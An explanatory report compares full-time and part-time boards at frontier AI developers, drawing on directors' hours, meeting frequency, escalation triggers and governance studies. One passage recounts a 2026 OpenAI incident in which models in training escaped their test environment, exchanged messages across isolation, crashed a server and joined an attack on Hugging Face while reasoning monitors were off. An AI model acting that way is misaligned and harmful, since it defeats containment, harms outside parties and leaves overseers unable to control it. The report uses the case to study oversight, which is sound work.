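# Full-time and part-time boards at frontier AI developers

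## What a board does at a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best-known examples outside China are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each answers to a board of directors, who bear legal responsibility for the company and who appoint, and can dismiss, its chief executive. Most directors have another main occupation, such as running a different company, investing or teaching, and give the developer some hours or days a month. A board of such people is a part-time board. On a full-time board, which is much rarer, directors from outside the company would oversee it as their main job, without managing it.

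Part-time boards are normal in business, but some people have begun to question them at AI developers. After a run of security incidents at OpenAI, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company's corporate restructuring, wrote that it was unclear whether a safety committee "composed only of part-time board members" could provide the oversight needed. Judging that complaint requires knowing what boards are for and what there is to oversee.

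### Owners, directors and managers

In an ordinary company, the shareholders are the owners. They provide money and elect the directors, but decide little else. The directors set the broad strategy, approve the largest commitments, oversee risk and choose the chief executive, who runs the company day to day with other executives. These roles can overlap. The chief executive usually sits on the board, and founders often manage a company and own much of it.

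An outside director is not an employee of the company. An independent director is an outside director who also has no ties that could sway their judgement. Independence is a matter of degree and is sometimes disputed. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, counted Donald Harrison as independent until he resigned in November 2026, although he worked for Alphabet, SpaceX's second-largest shareholder and a rival in AI, as Hindustan Times' *SpaceX director resigns from board one day after US elections* reported. Not For Private Gain points out a possible conflict at OpenAI, where two directors who recently joined its boards run companies that are notable OpenAI customers.

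Every director has fiduciary duties, which the law imposes on people who look after another's interests. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and pay attention before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Both duties are the same for a director who works two days a month as for one who works twenty.

A company's legal form determines what counts as its interest. In a conventional corporation, that is ultimately the interest of the shareholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a PBC, and according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it warns investors in its share prospectus that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, reducing near-term shareholder value. A nonprofit has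 no shareholders, and its directors serve its mission.

Boards do much of their work in committees, which are groups of directors assigned to a particular subject. The classic example is the audit committee. Committees can also be temporary. SpaceX and Tesla have each formed one to negotiate a possible merger, with two directors on SpaceX's and three on Tesla's, according to Business Standard's *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its two members as Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the current chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan therefore serves on the board part-time.

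The five developers fit these roles together in different ways. The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Developer | Legal form | Top overseeing body | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC (OpenAI Group) under the control of a nonprofit (OpenAI Foundation) | Board of the Foundation, above the Group's own board | The Foundation appoints and can replace the Group's directors |
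| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, preparing to list its shares | Board of directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority; the founders' shares carry most weight in electing the rest |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, inside Alphabet, a conventional listed corporation | Alphabet's board | Shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most votes |
| Meta | Conventional listed corporation | Meta's board | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg, chairman and chief executive, holds most votes |
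| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed Texas corporation | SpaceX's board | Elon Musk controls the election of the whole board |

Some of these entries are recent and may change. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that precedes a US stock-market listing. The company had not yet listed when ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) appeared in mid-November. SpaceX acquired xAI in February (Fortune, 2026) and sold shares to the public in June. A merger with Tesla would change that row again.

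The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the OpenAI Group have nearly the same members. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom the Foundation has since added to its board and to the SSC. Both are only non-voting observers on the Group's board.

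The last column matters because a board's strongest power is that it can dismiss the chief executive. At SpaceX the chief executive is also the chairman, and holds over 82% of the votes according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). He could therefore remove the directors who oversee him, even if they worked full time. At SpaceX, Alphabet and, to a lesser extent, Meta, the board also oversees other large businesses, from rockets to search advertising, which leaves it less time for AI safety.

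### From advising managers to monitoring them

*The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005* (Gordon 2007) documents a shift in American boards from advising executives to monitoring them. A common account instead says that boards managed companies early in the twentieth century and monitored the managers by its end. That is fairly accurate as a description of the law, since until 1974 the company statute of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, gave the board the job of managing the business. In practice, executives were doing that job well before then.

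The typical board of 1950 consisted of senior executives, outsiders with close business ties such as the company's banker or lawyer, and a few nominally independent people whom the chief executive had picked. It served as his sounding board. In a sample of 81 mostly large companies that survived from 1950 to 2000, employees held 49% of board seats at the start and 16% at the end. Independent directors' share of large-company board seats rose from about 20% to about 75% in 2005. Gordon compiled this second series from studies that used different definitions, so the direction is more certain than the exact figures.

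Scandals drove much of the change in the role of boards. When the Penn Central railroad collapsed in 1970, it emerged that its directors had known little about its condition, though they had approved more than $100 million in dividends over the previous two years. A year later the business scholar Myles Mace reported, after long fieldwork, that executives could count on their directors not to ask hard questions. The Watergate investigations then exposed illegal corporate campaign contributions and probable bribes abroad. More than fifty companies faced prosecution or enforcement action, and some 400 others confessed. Outside directors had mostly known nothing, and under a 1963 Delaware ruling they had no duty to look for wrongdoing unless something made them suspicious.

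The monitoring board, which the legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg set out in a 1976 book, prevailed over other remedies. Its directors would judge the managers' performance from a distance, and committees of independent directors would check the accounts. The share of manufacturing companies with an audit committee rose from 19% in 1967 to 93% in 1977.

These reforms made part-time service the norm, more or less as a side effect. An executive on the board works at the company every day and knows it well, but he is judging his own boss. An independent director cannot work for the company, so unless retired, he has to earn a living elsewhere. Boards therefore became more independent of management but knew less about the company. Also in 1976, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and his co-authors Mark Green and Joel Seligman called for a federal law requiring the largest corporations to have full-time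 directors, but Congress never passed one.

In practice, boards have not always monitored well. Lorsch (2013) recalls in *America's Changing Corporate Boardrooms* that when he and Elizabeth MacIver studied boards in the late 1980s, directors were still acting more like pawns than like the potentates the law intended. He adds that by 2001 many boards had improved, though not all. Meanwhile, the job of monitoring grew. Gilson and Gordon (2019) give the example of JPMorgan Chase in *Board 3.0*. The bank's board shrank from 24 directors in 1975 to 11 or 12 by 2002, on the theory that small boards monitor best, while its workforce grew from under 10,000 people in 1976 to over 250,000 in 2017.

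How could a dozen outsiders with little time keep watch over something that size? Gordon's answer is the stock price. As disclosure rules tightened, share prices came to carry more information about how well a company was doing, and a director could read them, along with the opinions of analysts, without spending weeks inside the firm. He offers this as an interpretation. It also has to live with an awkward finding, which he reports himself, that studies comparing companies have found no convincing link between independent directors and better performance. (He thinks the benefits show up across the whole economy, where such comparisons cannot detect them.)

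If Gordon is right about the stock price, the case for part-time monitoring applies poorly to AI safety. No market provides a daily measure of how well a company contains its models. A share price may fall after an accident, but by then it is too late for directors to prevent the accident. At OpenAI, the share price is also legally irrelevant to safety decisions. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* quotes Delaware's attorney general as saying that on safety and security issues the directors of the PBC "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". Directors who oversee safety have to get their information from inside the company, either from the executives or by looking for themselves.

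### The safety decisions

The most visible safety decision is whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. Developers publish safety frameworks that set out which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. Each developer makes major releases perhaps several times a year. Each release has a date, a file of test results and a yes-or-no answer, so a board can handle the decision well. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the power to halt a release.

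Decisions to start a very large training run are at least as rare, since a run ties up enormous amounts of computing power for a long time. The question of whether to continue a run can arise at any point, because a model gains abilities while it trains. The framework calls for OpenAI to stop developing a model that it assesses as having reached a "critical" level in certain fields. In August 2026, with its model Astra close to that level in hacking ability, the company paused some training and evaluation work. It restarted its largest run on 28 August.

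Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company before or without public release, involves a constant series of small decisions. For each test, someone must decide which network connections the test environment has and whether automatic monitoring is switched on. Engineers make such decisions every day, and most would look trivial on a board agenda.

The worst incident on public record at a frontier developer resulted from decisions like these. Not For Private Gain describes the incident, drawing largely on OpenAI's own disclosures. In the spring of 2026, models in training at OpenAI learned to exploit their environment and reach the internet. In May a team noticed that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to a test of hacking skills and advised that stopping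 the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed testing on 7 July. Around 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Its tools for monitoring the models' reasoning had not been running on those tests.

The campaign group is arguing for a position, and hindsight makes each of these choices look worse than it may have looked at the time, but the dates are still instructive. The choices that mattered were whether to stop a test, whether to restart it and how closely to watch it, at a time when nobody was releasing anything. Ten days passed between the warning of 27 June and the restart.

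The remaining kind of decision, responding to incidents, has no timetable. A serious incident may occur once or twice a year and require a response within hours. Minor ones are more frequent; an OpenAI employee admitted that related incidents had "been happening for a while". It is often hard to tell early on whether an incident is serious. All these frequencies are rough inferences from the nature of the work and the events of 2026, not from any company's own count.

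### Hours, meetings and decisions

People who say that a board should be "more involved" may want directors to work more hours, meet more often, or decide more matters themselves. Directors' hours affect how much they understand, while how often the board meets affects how long a problem waits before the board can act on it as a group. What the board decides itself depends on what it delegates. It gives executives the authority to make some classes of decision, but stays responsible for the results. It keeps others as reserved decisions, which executives may not make without its approval.

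How often a board meets, how much its directors learn about the company, and which decisions it reserves for itself can vary separately. A board could meet every week and learn little if its directors only skim the papers beforehand. A full-time director might attend six formal meetings a year and spend the other days reading incident logs and talking to engineers. Major releases are few enough that a part-time board can reserve the decision on each one for itself. Even a full-time board could not approve the settings of every test.

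In the 27 June case, it is not public whether anyone told the SSC about the suspicious activity. A director with more time for the role might already have heard about the agents' messages in May and seen the connection. A meeting in the following ten days would have helped only if somebody had put the matter on the agenda. An escalation trigger is an event defined in advance that obliges executives to inform the board or to stop until it decides. Such a trigger could have brought the question to the board regardless of the meeting schedule, and it would have taken almost none of the directors' time until the event occurred. The directors would then have needed to understand what the engineers were telling them.

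## How many hours directors give

OpenAI appears to be the only frontier AI developer with a public figure for its directors' hours. Like other US nonprofits, the OpenAI Foundation has to file a public annual tax return, Form 990. Part VII of the form lists each director's average weekly hours and pay. Companies listed on US exchanges disclose directors' pay and the number of board meetings, but not how many hours directors work.

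### What OpenAI reported

For 2022, OpenAI reported 3 hours a week for each of six outside directors, plus another 3 at related organisations for Tasha McCauley. Its *Form 990* for 2023 lists the same 3 hours for all eight outside directors who served during that year. The 2024 form lists 5 hours, again for all eight. Over a full year, these weekly figures come to 156 and 260 hours.

Pay changed more than hours did. Two of the six outside directors received $75,000 each in 2022, and none received anything in 2023. In 2024 all eight were paid, from $53,494 for Zico Kolter, who joined in August, to $143,702 for Lawrence Summers. Together they received about $971,000, all of it from organisations related to the nonprofit. A director who earned $140,000 and worked 260 hours made about $540 an hour. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page that collects the nonprofit's returns, lists most outside directors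 as receiving nothing from 2016 to 2023, though Shivon Zilis received $200,000 in 2020.

OpenAI estimated these hours itself, and several details suggest that nobody measured them. The figure is identical for every outside director in a given year. Kolter chairs the SSC but is listed at 5 hours a week, the same as outside directors who don't. Summers and Bret Taylor joined the board in late November 2023, and Reid Hoffman had left by that spring, but all three are listed at 3 hours a week for the year. Emmett Shear, who was chief executive for about three days in November 2023, is listed at 40 hours a week with pay of $3,720. This suggests that the average covers only a person's time in the post, so the 260-hour total applies only to directors who served all year.

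OpenAI's audit committee, made up of independent directors, approves the return, and every director receives a copy before filing. The directors could correct a badly wrong figure, but they have little reason to argue about whether 5 hours should be 4 or 8. The form does not require time sheets, so the true figure could be higher or lower. It is also hard to tell whether the rise from 3 to 5 reflects more work or a new guess by whoever filled in the form after directors began receiving pay.

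Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who specialises in nonprofits, warned in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) that these forms capture OpenAI's activities poorly. He was talking about its charitable mission, but a single average is also a poor measure of directors' time.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on a newer return, for 2025, but the report covers the foundation's assets and grants, not its directors' hours. The 2024 figures predate the October 2025 restructuring and the 2026 security incidents, either of which could have added a good deal of work.

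### How that compares with other boards

In surveys from the late 2010s by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a membership body for American directors, directors of public companies reported spending roughly 250 hours a year on each board on average, including preparation and travel. These figures are self-reported and come from directors who chose to answer.

Banks may be a closer comparison, because a bank's failure can harm people who never dealt with it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the British government asked David Walker, a veteran banker and regulator, to examine how bank boards had performed. The Walker Review (2009) recommended that a major bank expect at least 30 to 36 days a year from several of its outside directors and write this into their letters of appointment. It also recommended that the chair give the bank around two-thirds of their working time.

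The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, judges whether each new bank director has enough time for the role, including some in reserve for a crisis. Under its *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021), the appointing bank has to state how much time the role needs, and the candidate has to list all other commitments. The guide sets no minimum number of days. EU law also limits a director of a significant bank to four non-executive directorships, or one executive and two non-executive ones, with seats within one group counting as a single seat.

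The table converts these figures to hours, assuming an eight-hour day and a working year of 225 days.

| Role | Time stated | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI outside director, 2022 and 2023 | 3 hours a week | 156 |
| OpenAI outside director, 2024 | 5 hours a week | 260 |
| US public-company director (NACD) | Yearly average | About 250 |
| Outside director of a major UK bank (Walker) | 30–36 days a year | 240–288 |
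| Chair of a major UK bank (Walker) | About two-thirds of full time | About 1,200 |
| Full-time director | 225 days a year | 1,800 |

If the 2024 figure is roughly right, OpenAI's outside directors gave about as much time as American directors usually report, and about as much as Walker wanted from bank directors. Critics who say the directors give too little time therefore have to argue that the usual amount is too little for a company like this. That argument is reasonable, because there is little evidence that the usual amount is enough. Walker's 30 to 36 days were a judgement about what the job required, and he had no study showing that banks become safer at that level.

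### How long the safety evidence takes to read

A rough calculation for one part of the job gives some idea of whether 260 hours is enough. Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the tests for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, was about 120 pages long.

Suppose that a developer makes six major releases in a year, which is a plausible pace for 2026, and that each comes with a card of 150 pages. A director reads 20 pages an hour, or one every three minutes. For each hour of reading, the director spends another hour questioning the evidence, by following up references, talking to the people who ran the tests and comparing notes with other directors. All four numbers are assumptions. The sum is:

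6 releases × (150 pages ÷ 20 pages an hour) × 2 = 90 hours a year

That is 35% of the 260 hours. The next table changes the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Hours a year | Share of 260 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 35% |
| Four releases with cards of 100 pages | 40 | 15% |
| Ten releases instead of six | 150 | 58% |
| Cards of 250 pages | 150 | 58% |
| Reading at 10 pages an hour | 180 | 69% |
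| Three hours of questioning for each hour of reading | 180 | 69% |
| Ten releases, cards of 250 pages, 10 pages an hour | 500 | 192% |

The estimated reading time ranges from a modest share of a director's total hours to nearly twice that total. It depends largely on how fast the director reads, which depends on how well they already know the subject. A director who has to look up many of the terms won't read 20 pages an hour.

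Even the first row gives an optimistic picture of what a director can do with the remaining 170 hours. Those hours have to cover the company's finances, executive pay, lawsuits, acquisitions and all other board business, as well as safety matters that never appear in a system card, such as incidents and the settings of internal tests. A card is also the developer's own summary, and a sceptical director might want to see some of the underlying results. But directors can divide the reading between them, which is partly what a safety committee is for.

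Timing may be a bigger problem than the yearly total. Under the starting assumptions, each release takes 15 hours, which is three weeks' work for a director who gives 5 hours a week. If the draft card arrives a week before the launch decision, the director has to triple their hours, skim, or ask for a delay. Someone who also runs another company may not have ten extra hours at short notice. The ECB wants candidates to have time in reserve because a director who averages 5 hours a week may not be able to work 15 when needed.

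### Great power and low engagement

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a more general complaint in his essay *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* (2022). He had sat on several such boards, including OpenAI's, where ProPublica's page lists him as an unpaid director from 2017 to 2021. (He later went to work for Anthropic.)

He argues that the board has enormous formal power, since it can dismiss the chief executive and change almost anything about the organisation. Yet its members are busy people who meet every few months and see little of what goes on. Their responsibility is also unclear, because the chief executive makes nearly all the decisions and nobody has fully settled which ones the board should worry about. A director who notices something odd may reasonably assume that it is someone else's business. Hardly anyone can hold the directors to account, since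 there are no shareholders to vote them out.

According to OpenAI's tax returns, the nonprofit's directors were also its only members in 2024, and the members elected the directors, so in effect the board chose itself. In November 2023, four directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within a week. Three of the four were outsiders listed on the tax return as working 3 hours a week. They could use the board's strongest power, but with so little time they had few chances to build the support among staff and investors that would have made the decision last. More hours might not have changed the outcome, since many employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them.

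Karnofsky was writing from experience and offered no data. His point about accountability is slightly overstated for OpenAI, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California can act against the directors of a charity, and both negotiated over OpenAI's restructuring. Still, if he is right that directors' responsibilities are unclear, adding hours would address only part of the problem. A director with 20 hours a week and no clear idea of the job might spend them on whatever the chief executive raises.

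### Directors with many seats

Researchers rarely know how many hours directors work, so they usually count board seats instead. They assume that someone who sits on four boards has less time for each.

*Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2006), by Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani, is the best-known study to find harm from busy boards. They followed 508 large American companies from 1989 to 1995. They counted an outside director as busy if the director held three or more board seats, and a board as busy if most of its outside directors were busy. Companies with busy boards had lower profits and lower market values relative to their assets. They were also less likely to dismiss the chief executive after poor results. In this respect, busy boards of independent directors resembled employee-dominated boards. Share prices tended to rise when a busy director left, and to fall when one of a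 company's directors became busy by taking a seat elsewhere.

The finding on dismissals is the most relevant to AI developers because it concerns monitoring rather than profit. But busy directors don't join boards at random, which weakens the comparison between companies. A company in slow decline might attract a different sort of director from a thriving one.

Two later studies dealt with this by finding events that changed directors' workloads for reasons unrelated to the company under study. Roie Hauser's *Busy Directors and Firm Performance* (2018) looked at mergers that abolished a whole board. The directors who lost their seats had more time for their other companies, which then became more profitable, and they became more likely to serve on committees there. *Distracted Directors* (2014), by Antonio Falato, Dalida Kadyrzhanova and Ugur Lel, looked at deaths of directors and chief executives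 that left some of the surviving directors with more committee work. Share prices then fell at the other companies where those directors sat. Both results make it more likely that lack of time itself does some damage.

Other studies found that busy directors did no harm, or even helped. In *Too Busy to Mind the Business?* (2003), Stephen Ferris, Murali Jagannathan and Adam Pritchard examined 1995 data on more than 3,000 American companies. Directors with several board seats did not avoid committee work, and their companies did not face more lawsuits for securities fraud. In *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?* (2013), Laura Casares Field, Michelle Lowry and Anahit Mkrtchyan found that busy directors raised the value of companies that had recently listed their shares. Such companies need advice and contacts, which people on many boards can provide. The benefit was smallest among the biggest, most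 established companies, which need monitoring more than advice.

The two groups of results are fairly consistent, since a busy director can be a good adviser but a poor monitor. An AI developer preparing to sell shares might gain commercially from directors with many connections, but their lack of time would weaken its safety oversight. None of the studies measured safety, so the effect on safety oversight is an inference.

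Seat counts also leave out any executive job a director holds, which probably takes up most of their time. Three of OpenAI's outside directors were running other companies in 2024: Taylor at Sierra, Adam D'Angelo at Quora and Fidji Simo at Instacart. A retired executive with four board seats may well have more free time than a chief executive with one, though only the retired executive would count as busy under the usual definition. The ECB's method of asking candidates about all their commitments is better in this respect.

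### What hours cannot show

Some directors can do more with the same 5 hours than others. Kolter, a professor of machine learning, can probably judge whether a test was well designed by reading a few pages about it. A director with a background in law or retail might need a week to do the same, or might never be able to and end up deferring to whichever engineer sounded most confident. That director could still be very good at spotting a conflict of interest, or an executive who keeps avoiding a question. But on technical disputes, extra hours help such a director only if some of them go to learning the subject.

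The value of a director's hours also depends on what the director gets to see. If executives choose all the documents, even a diligent director will learn mainly the executives' view. An hour with the engineers who ran a test may be more useful than ten hours with the slides that summarise it. Tax returns don't show how directors divide their time between talking to engineers and reading slides.

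Directors also have to be willing to object. Walker asked bank directors for more days, but he concluded that the boards' main failings before the crisis were in how people behaved rather than how the boards were organised. Too few directors had challenged the executives. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, is the standard example of how little expertise and information can achieve when directors don't object. The chair of its audit committee was an accounting professor and a former dean of Stanford's business school, and the auditors had told the committee that some of Enron's accounting was high-risk. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2002 that the directors had not objected or asked for a second opinion.

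## How often a board should meet

Individual directors have almost no power of their own, so a director who objects to something usually has to wait for a meeting to change it. Under Delaware law, a board acts either by a majority vote at a meeting or by a written consent that every director signs. The law sets no minimum number of meetings, so companies choose their own schedules.

### Meetings, signatures and phone calls

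Boards usually schedule their regular meetings well in advance and use them for recurring business such as the accounts, the budget and executives' pay. Under Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, the board typically has one scheduled meeting each quarter, plus special meetings as needed.

A board holds a special meeting when something comes up, such as a takeover offer or an accident. The company's bylaws determine who may call one and how much notice the other directors must get, often a day or two. The power to call one matters most when the chief executive does not want the meeting. Mark Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive of Meta, but the lead independent director, whom the independent directors choose each year, can also call a special meeting, according to Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Under the charter of Alphabet's *Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation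 Committee*, any member can call a committee meeting.

Written consent is faster still, since directors can sign electronically within hours without finding a time to meet. Every director has to sign, so one refusal is enough to force a meeting. The method suits routine approvals. In 2025 Alphabet's compensation committee met five times and acted by written consent 18 times, according to the company's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Written consent would be a poor way to decide on a contested model release, because directors who sign separately don't hear one another's questions. A director with a vague doubt may sign, when a colleague's question at a meeting would have turned the doubt into an objection.

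The remaining channel is informal contact, such as a chair phoning the chief executive or a director visiting the company to talk to engineers. Directors can't decide anything this way, but they may learn enough to call a special meeting. Informal contact often leaves no record, though, and a chief executive who talks mainly to friendly directors can leave the others badly informed.

### How long a problem waits

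Suppose that a board meets every T days and that a problem arises at a random moment. The problem is as likely to arise just after a meeting as just before the next one. The wait can therefore be anything from zero to T days, with equal probability, and on average it is half the interval:

average wait = T ÷ 2

| Schedule | Average wait | Longest wait | Chance of a meeting within ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
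| Quarterly | 46 days | 91 days | 11% |
| Every two months | 30 days | 61 days | 16% |
| Eight times a year | 23 days | 46 days | 22% |
| Monthly | 15 days | 30 days | 33% |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 7 days | 100% |

The last column uses ten days because testing restarted ten days after the warning at OpenAI on 27 June 2026. A board that meets quarterly would have had about a one-in-nine chance of meeting in that period.

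The more often a board meets, the less an extra meeting shortens the average wait for the next one. Going from quarterly to monthly meetings adds eight meetings a year and cuts the average wait by 30 days, or almost four days per added meeting. Going from monthly to weekly adds 40 meetings a year and cuts the wait by 12 days, or about seven hours per added meeting.

The formula also requires evenly spaced meetings, and real ones tend to cluster. When the gaps vary, a problem is more likely to fall into a long gap than a short one, simply because long gaps take up more of the year. The average wait is then the sum of the squared gaps divided by twice their total length. Take a board that meets eight times a year, but in pairs a week apart, so that gaps of 7 and 84 days alternate. Its average wait is:

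(7² + 84²) ÷ (2 × 91) = 39 days

If the same eight meetings were evenly spaced, the average wait for the next one would be 23 days. The second meeting of each pair therefore does little to help with an unexpected problem, although it may be very useful for finishing the previous week's discussion.

An escalation trigger can shorten the wait without adding any scheduled meetings. Suppose that a quarterly board has a trigger that leads to a special meeting within two days, but that staff report only a share p of the events it is meant to cover. The rest wait for the next scheduled meeting. The average becomes:

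average wait = 2p + 46(1 − p)

The average is about 6 days if staff report 90% of events and 24 days if they report 50%. The quarterly board matches a monthly board without a trigger when staff report about 70% of events, and a weekly board without a trigger when they report about 97%.

These figures overstate the benefit of the trigger. The 15-day average with a trigger combines many short waits with some very long ones, and the events that staff fail to report may well be the most dangerous, because nobody has understood them, as with the agents' messages at OpenAI in May 2026. The formula also assumes that an unreported problem will come up at the next scheduled meeting, but it may not.

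Scheduled meetings do have the advantage of giving the board some chance to hear about events that no trigger covers, provided that those attending know about them. Calling a special meeting is a serious step, and an employee or director with only a suspicion may hesitate to take it. At a regular meeting, a director can ask whether anything unusual has happened without accusing anyone.

### How often existing boards meet

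Companies listed in the US report how many board and committee meetings they hold in the proxy statement, which they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. The table gives the counts for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and develops its own AI models.

| Meetings | Alphabet, 2025 | Meta, 2025 | Microsoft, year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 8 | 8 | 6 |
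| Audit | 13 | 11 | 8 |
| Pay | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Nominations and governance | 4 | Same committee as pay | 4 |
| Risk, privacy or public policy | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 31 | 30 | 27 |

Meta reorganised its committees in June 2025, so its audit figure combines six meetings of the old committee with five of its successor, which also covers privacy. The five meetings in the row below combine three of a former privacy committee with two of a new risk and strategy committee. Microsoft's figures come from its *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025). The company filed its next proxy statement on 21 October 2026, as Bishop reported in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (2026).

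Many of the about 30 board and committee meetings a year are held together, so directors gather less often than every 12 days. Microsoft holds its quarterly board and committee meetings in two-day sessions. If each of its four committees met at every session, those four sessions included 20 of Microsoft's 27 meetings. Committees also share members. Alphabet's audit and risk committees consist of the same three people, one of whom, Robin Washington, also chairs the compensation committee. If she held all those seats throughout 2025 and missed nothing, she attended 27 of Alphabet's 31 meetings, while a director on no committee would have attended eight.

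The meeting counts don't measure how much time went to AI safety. The Microsoft committee that oversees responsible AI policies met four times, but it also covers climate change, trade, antitrust and several other subjects. Microsoft's full board reviews cybersecurity at least once a quarter. Meta's audit and privacy committee oversees generative AI compliance as well as the accounts and a privacy programme that a federal consent order requires. Alphabet's risk committee met only once because it was set up in October 2025. In 2026, Alphabet's board recommended that shareholders reject a proposal on board oversight of AI, arguing that the whole board was already responsible for AI risk and that the existing committees were enough.

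No comparable public counts exist for the boards of OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX. OpenAI's nonprofit must report on its tax return whether it kept records of its board meetings, but not how many it held. US securities rules require companies to state the number in a proxy statement but not in the prospectus for a first listing, so Anthropic did not have to disclose it when it filed to sell shares. SpaceX, which listed only in June, would normally publish its first count before its first annual meeting as a listed company.

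According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its prospectus, the company intends to use Nasdaq's exemptions from some governance rules, which are available when one person controls the votes. The exemptions don't cover Nasdaq's requirement that independent directors meet regularly without executives, which the exchange expects them to do at least twice a year. If they met only twice a year, the average wait for the next of these meetings would be three months.

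### What studies of meeting frequency found

In *A Modest Proposal for Improved Corporate Governance* (1992), the corporate lawyer Martin Lipton and Jay Lorsch, who had documented how passive directors were in the 1980s, argued that the most common problem for directors was lack of time. They proposed that boards meet for a full day at least every two months, with one longer session a year on strategy. The boards of all three companies in the table now meet at least that often, so adopting the proposal at an AI developer would not be a radical step.

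Michael Jensen, a financial economist, argued in *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems* (1993) that the board of a healthy company should be fairly inactive, and that it becomes important mainly when the company's other controls fail. He also pointed out that the chief executive usually sets the agenda and controls the information that directors receive. If so, meeting more often may only give directors more presentations from management. Jensen's argument works best where directors can easily tell that the controls have failed, and they are less likely to notice a failure to contain an AI model than a fall in a retailer's sales.

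The best-known test of the question is *Board meeting frequency and firm performance* (Vafeas, 1999), which studied 307 companies from 1990 to 1994. Companies whose boards met more often had lower market values, but Vafeas found that this was because boards met more after the share price had fallen. The result therefore doesn't show that frequent meetings waste time or get in the way of good management.

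He also found that operating performance improved after years in which a board had met unusually often. This is some evidence, though not very strong, that the extra meetings helped. Companies often recover somewhat after an exceptionally bad year whatever the board does, and a board in a crisis may also replace the chief executive or sell a division, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the number of meetings rather than from what the directors decided at them.

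Later work has only partly solved the problem of cause and effect. In *Board Meetings, Committee Structure, and Firm Value* (2010), Ivan Brick and N. K. Chidambaran used data on American companies from 1999 to 2005 and tried to separate the effect of board activity on performance from the reverse effect. They found that more activity raised firm value, but their method depends on assumptions that are difficult to check. A rule that forced some boards to meet more often, but not other similar boards, would allow a better test. No published study appears to have used such a rule to measure the effect on safety.

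Part of the difficulty is that companies rarely publish what happens at board meetings. *Board meetings dynamics and information diffusion* (2022) describes them as still a "dark room" to researchers, with only a handful of studies on how often they take place. Meeting counts are also hard to compare between boards of different sizes. *The changing nature of corporate board activity* points out that five directors who meet ten times do not necessarily put in more effort than ten directors who meet five times. Changes within one company are easier to interpret, because the size of its board changes slowly. Microsoft's board met nine times in the year to June 2023 and six times in the year to June 2025. The earlier year included a disputed bid for the games company Activision Blizzard, which may account for some of the difference.

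Lipton and Lorsch wanted boards to meet more often, but British boards seem to have done the opposite. Hahn (2007), in *Vanishing Board Meetings*, found that the largest listed companies in the UK were choosing to hold fewer full-board meetings and settling on similar frequencies, although no outside rule required it. If companies copy one another's schedules, the usual number of meetings is a poor guide to the best number, especially for a company with unusual risks.

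What directors discuss may matter more than how often they meet. *Frequencies of board meetings* (Ji, 2019) counts meetings by topic, using the independent directors' reports that Chinese listed companies publish. Where directors more often discussed investments, acquisitions and the use of money from share sales, the chief executive's pay was more closely tied to the company's performance. Where they more often discussed appointments of directors and senior managers, the chief executive's pay and dismissal were both less closely tied to performance. These are correlations, and they concern executives' incentives rather than accidents, but they are a reason to be cautious about any study that treats all meetings alike.

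### Why firm value is a poor measure of safety

Most of this research judges boards by profits or market value, which can fall when a board makes a good safety decision. Suppose postponing a release would cost a developer $1 billion in profit but remove a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the shareholders $20 billion and everyone else $500 billion. Removing the risk is worth $0.2 billion to the shareholders, so postponing leaves them $0.8 billion worse off and everyone else $5 billion better off. A study of firm value would count postponing as a failure. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares.

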